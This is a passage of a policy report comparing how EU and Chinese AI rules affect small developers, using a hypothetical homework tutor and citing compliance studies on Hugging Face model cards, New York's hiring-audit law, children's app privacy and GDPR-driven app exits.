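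The result was Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have applied. The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had proposed tying the dates to when the standards were ready, but the final dates are fixed, so makers could still face the duties without a complete set of standards.

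A high-risk system that goes on sale before its deadline is generally exempt from the new duties until its maker significantly changes the design. This gives firms a reason to launch in November 2027 rather than January 2028. The exemption may not last long for AI products, because their makers change them often.

National enforcement is also behind schedule. Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025, and many missed the deadline. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that market surveillance authorities gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but can use them only where a member state has set up an authority. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus gives the AI Office, part of the Commission, a larger enforcement role, mainly over companies that build products on their own general-purpose models.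 The AI Office will therefore oversee a few large companies, leaving the many small ones to 27 national systems that vary widely in readiness.

The shortage of notified bodies should cause fewer problems than it did for medical devices, since most Annex III systems don't need one. Makers of AI medical software will be affected most, because they depend on the same notified bodies that were already overloaded. The Commission proposed letting these bodies apply once for permission under both the AI Act and medical device law, which would save time but not increase the number of assessors.

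### Concessions to small firms in Europe

The AI Act's high-risk duties apply to small firms too, but in a somewhat lighter form. Small companies can use a simplified form for their technical documents, and certifiers must take their size into account when setting fees. Firms with fewer than ten employees can also simplify parts of the quality management requirement. This could help considerably, because a new quality management system was by far the largest item in the 2021 cost estimates. How much it saves depends on guidance and on how strict officials are.

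Small firms also get priority access to "regulatory sandboxes", where they can test a product under official supervision. A firm that follows the authority's guidance there in good faith will not be fined for breaking the Act. The Omnibus moved the deadline for setting up these sandboxes to 2 August 2027, according to the law firm VdA. That is only four months before the Annex III duties begin, so many firms will probably have to comply before they can get this help.

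The concession on fines for small companies may be too generous. A large company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the limit for a small company is the lower of the two. If the tutoring firm sells €200,000 of subscriptions to schools each year, the largest possible fine is €6,000. Compliance costs about €30,000 a year, so the fine alone would not deter the firm even if the authorities were certain to catch it. An order to withdraw the tutor would hurt the firm much more, and officials will have to rely on such orders to make small firms comply.

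### Open-source exemptions and downstream developers

The AI Act largely exempts free and open-source software, unless someone puts it on the market as a high-risk system or uses it in a way that the Act bans or subjects to transparency duties. A student can therefore publish an open-source homework tutor without an assessment. But the exemption does not cover a firm that sells the student's code to schools for grading.

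Under separate rules, developers of general-purpose models must normally document them for the authorities and for companies that build on them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the duty to inform downstream companies generally doesn't apply to models with a free and open-source licence, unless they are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". Under the Commission's guidelines, a model with open weights doesn't qualify for this exemption if its licence restricts commercial use or limits the number of users. Meta's licence for its Llama models seems to fail this test because it requires very large companies to ask for permission.

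The exemption helps people who publish models but makes compliance harder for firms that use them. If the tutoring firm sells to schools and builds on a freely licensed model, it must explain how it checked its data and controlled its risks, but the model's developer doesn't have to give it the information it needs. The firm may have to guess, test the model itself, or pay for a closed model that comes with documentation.

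Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become its legal provider and take on duties for the modification. The Commission's guidelines suggest a cut-off of one-third of the compute that went into training the original. To see how far a small firm is from this, take a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token:

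6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10²³ FLOP.

One-third of this is about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. If the tutoring firm fine-tunes the model on 5,000 exercises of 500 tokens each and goes through them three times, it processes 7.5 million tokens and uses about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. It would need over 600,000 times as much compute to reach the cut-off.

The compute threshold exempts almost every small developer from a provider's duties. As Gomes objected, it also exempts anyone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model. A rule based on what changed in the model would cover more of the dangerous cases, but thousands of fine-tuners would have to test their models to find out whether it applied to them, whereas they can estimate their compute with simple arithmetic.

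### The same tutor under both systems

The following table shows roughly what the tutoring firm would have to do. It assumes that the European rules apply as currently scheduled.

| What the firm does | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Rents a filed model and sells the tutor to parents | Registers with the local CAC office | Tells users they are talking to an AI, usually with no assessment before sale |
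| Rents a filed model and sells the tutor to schools for marking | Registers with the local CAC office | Assesses the tutor itself, from December 2027 |
| Fine-tunes downloaded weights and sells to parents from its own server | Probably files in full | Same as for a rented model |
| Only publishes the fine-tuned weights | Apparently no filing | Usually nothing |

China's approach is much easier to enforce on small producers, because a missing filing number is easy to notice. In Europe, an official who finds an AI tutor without a CE mark must first determine whether it is high-risk, which may depend on a sentence in the user manual. The EU database will not help much, because a firm that wrongly considers its product low-risk will see no reason to register it.

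China regulates every public chatbot, including many that could do little harm. The EU concentrates on decisions about jobs, loans and school places, where a mistake can change someone's life. It also leaves hobbyists almost entirely alone, while a Chinese hobbyist without a business licence may have no practical way to offer a public service legally. The drawback of the EU's approach is that nobody checks an AI tutor sold to parents before a child uses it, even though it could be just as dangerous to a suicidal pupil as the version used in schools.

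Both systems struggle to verify what small firms tell them. Chinese officials test large models themselves before launch but review registered apps less closely. In Europe, the maker of an Annex III system usually does its own assessment, and perhaps no one else reads it until something goes wrong. European inspectors have found high failure rates among toys and electronics, which is a good reason to expect many poor assessments.

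Neither system does much to prevent the catastrophic risks that concern Anthropic and Hassabis when the threat comes from a small developer. The Chinese standard's 31 risks include terrorism and harm to health, but Özcan and colleagues note that China's measures focus more on content control, intellectual property and user rights than on testing for unexpected abilities. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that the Chinese rules cover AI output more completely than any other regime but don't cover agents. The CAC did include agents in its 2026 campaign, so officials can evidently apply the general rules to some of them. In Europe, the duties for systemic risk apply to the largest models, and a small developer that fine-tunes a model stays far below the cut-off.

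### Speech and innovation

The most serious harm the Chinese system does is to free speech. A company cannot legally launch a chatbot that freely criticises the Communist Party, and the question sets give companies a strong reason to train their models to avoid such answers. When DeepSeek's chatbot became famous in January 2025, journalists found that it would not discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The limit on refusals helps only a little, because a model can answer a question about Chinese history by repeating the official account.

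Small firms have particular reason to be cautious. Their registration depends on a local office that negotiates with applicants in private, and "public opinion" and "social mobilisation" have no precise definition. A firm that cannot afford a dispute will block anything doubtful. This problem comes from the content rules and the discretion of officials, not from registration itself. A government could keep the lighter procedure for apps built on an assessed model and test for dangerous medical advice instead of political dissent. It would still have to resist adding other grounds for refusal, since an official who can refuse a launch number for one reason can easily be given others.

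The effect of filing on innovation is harder to judge. The growth in new Chinese companies suggests that filing has not severely held back the industry, but nobody knows how many more would have started without it. Small developers who would rather run their own models probably lose the most.

In Europe, companies complained about the effect on innovation before the main duties applied. In July 2025, more than forty chief executives, including those of Airbus and the French AI company Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years, objecting to unclear and overlapping rules. Civil society groups opposed the Omnibus that followed, arguing that it weakened protections people had fought for. It would have been unfair to enforce duties in August 2026 that no standard explained, but companies now have another year in which they can sell AI systems for screening job applicants without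 the assessment that lawmakers considered necessary in 2024.

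## How small AI developers and users have behaved under existing rules

On 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act's transparency rules began to apply, and the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that neglect the documentation duties for general-purpose models. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues waited a month, then searched Hugging Face for signs that developers had responded, and found very few. As in studies of hiring software and mobile apps, researchers could count the people who visibly complied but often could not tell whether everyone else was breaking the law.

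### Mentions of the AI Act on Hugging Face

The researchers searched more than 4.2 million "cards" (owners' descriptions of their models, datasets and apps), a million public discussions about these projects and 73 million notes that developers attached to changes in their files. They searched for "AI Act", the abbreviation "AIA", the Act's full name and its official number. Two people independently read all 3,332 matches and agreed on how to classify 96% of them.

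They discarded more than half of the matches, many because "aia" is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands. That left 1,394 cards (about one in 3,000), 41 discussions and 132 change notes.

| What the text does | Cards | Discussions | Change notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims compliance or assigns responsibility for it | 1,128 | 16 | 63 |
| Explains or reproduces the Act | 137 | 7 | 34 |
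| Offers a tool for complying | About 117 | 3 | 35 |
| Argues that the Act does not apply | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports an alleged violation | 2 or 3 | 15 | 0 |

The statements in the first row are usually no longer than a paragraph. Some owners wrote that their model complied with the Act, and others that users in the EU were responsible for obeying it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that the statements dealt more with who was responsible than with how anyone had complied. Most of these owners cited nothing an official could check, whereas a European toymaker who signs a declaration must at least have a technical file to support it.

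Some owners had also misunderstood the law. One argued that the Act's rules for general-purpose models did not apply because training had used less than 10²³ FLOP. That threshold comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines. The owner of a model below it can still have duties that depend on how people use the model.

Users did little to police each other. One person started 10 of the 15 discussions that alleged violations, and in three of them other users reported that person as a spammer. A regulator that relied on complaints from the site's users would have received only five from anyone else.

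### Why silence is not proof of a violation

The AI Act does not require a model card to mention it, and small developers who only publish a model usually have few or no duties under it. Developers of open general-purpose models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, but they could do this on their own website or without naming the Act. The study also left out non-English text and repositories with restricted access. Some developers whose cards did not mention the Act had more time to comply, because generative systems already on the market did not need machine-readable marks in their output until 2 December.

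The study cannot produce a compliance rate because nobody knows how many of the three million models on the site have duties under the Act. It found 955 model cards that claimed compliance or assigned responsibility. That would be over 95% of the models with duties if there were 1,000 of them, but less than 1% if there were 100,000.

Some of the developers who say nothing about compliance are probably breaking the rules. The Act's open-source exemption depends on the licence, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite research in which only 37.8% of models on the site declared a machine-readable licence. They also note that developers commonly make statements about compliance with the EU's data protection law, which began to apply eight years before these rules. Developers may start writing similar statements about the AI Act once the Commission has fined someone.

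### What the documentation contains

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face for the kind of information that the Act asks for, whether or not the developers mentioned the Act. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, test results and computing needs. About 65% covered safety testing and about 60% covered bias, often superficially. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about usage, so officials would have trouble comparing them.

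The researchers also automated the work. For each of 50 models, their program searched the web for documentation on a list of topics. Three language models then classified each topic as covered in detail, only mentioned or left out, by majority vote. Checking all 50 models cost less than $3. Large developers such as xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while smaller ones scored between 40% and 65%.

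The lowest marks were for safety. Together, the 50 models lost 116 of the 200 points available for documenting tests of child safety, and 148 of the 200 for documenting deceptive behaviour. A firm looking for a base model for a children's tutor would often have found nothing about child safety.

A developer can get a low score without having broken the law. The researchers chose the weights themselves and based the list of topics partly on Annex IV of the AI Act, which sets out the technical documents for high-risk systems. Makers of those systems must keep the documents ready for officials but don't have to publish them. A high score also doesn't show that a model is safe, since xAI was among the best performers despite the sexualised images from its chatbot Grok.

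Documentation for datasets is worse. *Regulatory compliance-readiness in the AI Supply Chain* (Kapitsaki, 2026) analysed 11,682 datasets on Hugging Face, mainly for compliance with privacy law. According to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, only 3.47% described their source data and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations. Kapitsaki included only datasets with a card and at least 500 downloads, so the average dataset probably has worse documentation. In an earlier study that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite, 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had documentation, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads.

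*The Operationalization Gap* (Sivizaca Conde, Rößler-von Saß and colleagues, 2026) checked 29,000 dataset descriptions for a complete record of where the data came from and who was responsible for it. Such records were exceptionally rare. Completeness was more closely related to how much attention a dataset received than to whether developers had trained models on it. This is a problem for regulators because a popular model can be trained on an obscure dataset with incomplete records.

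Large companies can be careless with paperwork too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 462 models and datasets that major organisations had labelled with permissive licences, and found that only seven included both the licence text and a copyright notice. None of Google's 116 or Meta's 133 did. If companies with large legal departments leave out a standard text file, we can infer little about a hobbyist who does the same.

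### New York's law on hiring software

New York City has tried a rule that should be easier to enforce, since it applies to employers with offices and job advertisements in the city. Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. According to *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a presentation by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers must notify candidates and get a "bias audit" of the tool within the year before they use it. An independent auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, and the employer posts a summary online.

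*Null Compliance* (2024) tested how visible the results were. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. Researchers then checked the students' findings. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

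The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent to applicants directly. The sample also came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and retailers or restaurants may behave differently. These limits matter less than the problem that the law lets employers decide whether it applies to them.

The law covers software that "substantially assists" a decision. Under the city's rules, software meets this test only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two banks rent the same program. The first gives the program's score a weight of 40% and the interview and CV 30% each, while the second gives the interview 40% and the score and CV 30% each. Only the first bank needs an audit. Applicants cannot see these weights, and the first bank could escape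 the law by changing them slightly, or by claiming that it had.

A missing audit could therefore mean that the employer has no such software, has never heard of the law, believes its software is exempt, is still looking for an auditor, or has hidden the result. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its software wasn't covered.

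### Why an employer might hide an audit

There is some evidence that employers hide bad results. Auditors report an "impact ratio", which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a program selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American lawyers commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But in a companion study, people who worked in the audit industry said that many tools on the market fell below 0.8. Several auditors also had clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

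Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can obey it with a very biased tool. But posting a ratio of 0.6 gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit under other laws. The maximum fine for not posting is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a large discrimination case could cost much more. In Becker's model, this risk discourages compliance, because posting the ratio raises the employer's chance of being punished for discrimination. A certification scheme for AI could also discourage compliance if developers had to publish failed safety tests that injured customers could use in court. This is an argument for giving the full results to a regulator and only the verdict to the public.

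### The state's audit of the city

The city learned about violations mainly from complaints, but applicants rarely have grounds to complain about software they cannot see. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the state auditors' test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

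The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving the independence of the companies' auditors and the data they had used. If all 17 were real, the department had caught about 6% of them, a much smaller share than Gujarat's factory-paid auditors had reported. The department had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

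Its review also covered only companies that had already posted something, so a company that ignored the law was unlikely to be contacted, even though one that posted a flawed audit could be investigated.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. The first claim is weak because the department had hardly looked. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better training and closer reviews. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. According to *Null Compliance*, the law gives the department no authority to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it could.

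*Null Compliance* recommends that the law cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer uses the score, and that employers post their audits in one public place. A missing audit would then be much easier to notice, as a missing filing number is in China. But employers would have to pay for audits of software that hardly affects their decisions. For AI tutors, a rule covering "any AI product sold to teach children" would give a developer less room to argue that it doesn't apply than one covering AI that "substantially influences" a child's education.

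### Testing a thousand apps a day

A small team can test an entire market when a rule is clear enough for a machine to check. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act generally requires apps for children under 13 to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information. In *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (2018), Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues tested 5,855 free Android apps whose developers had promised Google that they complied with the Act.

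The researchers modified the phones' operating system to record when an app read sensitive data, and monitored where the app sent it. A program called the Monkey then tapped and swiped at random in each app for ten minutes. If random taps could make an app send a child's location to an advertiser, the app was not getting verifiable consent from a parent first. With eight phones, the team could test about 1,000 apps a day. At that rate, testing one app from each of the 100,000 developers in the worked example would take about 100 days.

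WeLiveSecurity (2018) gives the overall result, which was that about 57% of the apps potentially violated the law. The individual findings vary in seriousness:

- 4.4% collected the user's location or data that could reveal it
- 18.8% sent identifying codes to companies whose own terms ban their use in children's apps
- 40% sent personal information or identifying codes without standard encryption at least once

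These violations are only potential because an app may send an identifying code without consent for some purposes, such as choosing an advertisement to match the game, and the researchers could not see what the recipients did with the codes. But the Monkey missed 39% of the screens that a human tester found, so it must have overlooked some violations.

Much of the trouble came from ready-made components that developers added to their apps. Facebook's component, for example, let a developer mark an app as intended for children. Of the 1,280 apps that used it, 92% either never sent this setting or marked the app as not intended for children. Many developers had probably never read the instructions for it. If Facebook had made the children's setting the default for apps in Google's family programme, it might have corrected more apps in a day than the authorities could have investigated in years.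 Similarly, the supplier of an AI tutor's base model could turn on its strictest self-harm protections for every customer that registers a children's product.

### Certified apps were little better

The same study contains some of the most direct evidence on certification. Under the children's privacy law, developers can have their apps approved by one of several private organisations in return for more lenient enforcement. Reyes and colleagues found 237 apps with such approval. About two-thirds sent identifying codes, and 32.9% sent them to companies that ban their use in children's apps, compared with 18.8% of all the apps tested. Of the 24 apps approved by TRUSTe, the company whose privacy seal Edelman had studied, ten sent location or contact information.

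Certified apps may differ from others for reasons unrelated to the certifier. A company that pays for certification probably has more advertising revenue to protect, and so more advertising components in its apps. Most of the certifiers also published no list of the apps they had approved, so the researchers had to find them through web searches and may have missed some. Still, an approved app should not send children's data to a company that refuses to accept it, whatever other apps do. Any of the certifiers could have found these transfers by running the apps on a phone and tapping at random for ten minutes.

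### Apps that disappeared after a privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, shows how small developers may respond to a rule that costs them money. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%.

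The researchers explain why a law can affect new apps differently from existing ones. Suppose a developer expects to spend €30,000 building an app and earn €35,000 from it. A new law then adds €5,000 in compliance costs and reduces the expected revenue to €31,000. The developer will not build the app, because it would now lose €4,000. But a developer who has already built the same app has already spent the €30,000, so keeping it on sale brings in €31,000 for €5,000 in new costs. The only existing apps that leave the market are those that earn almost nothing.

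Consumers would probably have missed some of the lost apps, because developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the law will eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%, not counting the value of better privacy.

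These figures may be too high. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, object that the study has no control group and leaves out a key variable, so it probably overestimates how many apps the law removed. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that a control group is hard to find, because the GDPR protects EU residents wherever the developer is based. Old and broken apps also disappear from app stores for many other reasons. The estimate of what consumers lost also depends on an economic model.

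The researchers' survey of 650 German app developers gives more direct evidence of the law's effect. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had developed. The survey missed developers who had already left the business, so the true shares may be higher. Developers complained most often about administrative burden, which 85% mentioned, and 36% said they did not know enough about the law's details.

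Few of these developers probably faced much risk of a fine. There were millions of apps, and European authorities had issued only 1,054 fines under the GDPR by April 2022, nearly four years after it took effect. One developer still reported removing several small apps to avoid the risk because the legal situation was so unclear. In New York, employers could use an unclear law as a reason to do nothing. An unclear rule may therefore drive out cautious developers while bold ones carry on, which is the opposite of what a safety regulator wants.

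The same has begun to happen with AI models. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues quote a developer who retired two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, partly to prepare for the AI Act, although existing copies still work.

### Measuring safety directly

The homework tutor could do well in every one of these studies and still harm a child. Its card might mention the AI Act and describe its training data, it might send no personal information to advertisers, and it might have stayed in the app store for years. Researchers used this public evidence because it was easy to collect. Only Reyes and colleagues observed how products behaved in use, and they tested for privacy, which can be checked in network traffic. To test how the tutor advises a suicidal pupil, someone would have to read its answers and judge them.

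A similar test for AI tutors would not be very expensive. Researchers could randomly choose 200 certified and 200 uncertified tutors, send each the same messages from an imaginary pupil in distress, and have psychologists grade the answers without knowing which tutors were certified. If 10% of the certified tutors and 20% of the others gave dangerous answers, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

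It still could not prove that certification had made the tutors safer, because careful firms might be more likely to apply. To find out, a regulator would have to choose at random which applicants got a thorough assessment and which only had to sign a declaration, as in the Gujarat trial.
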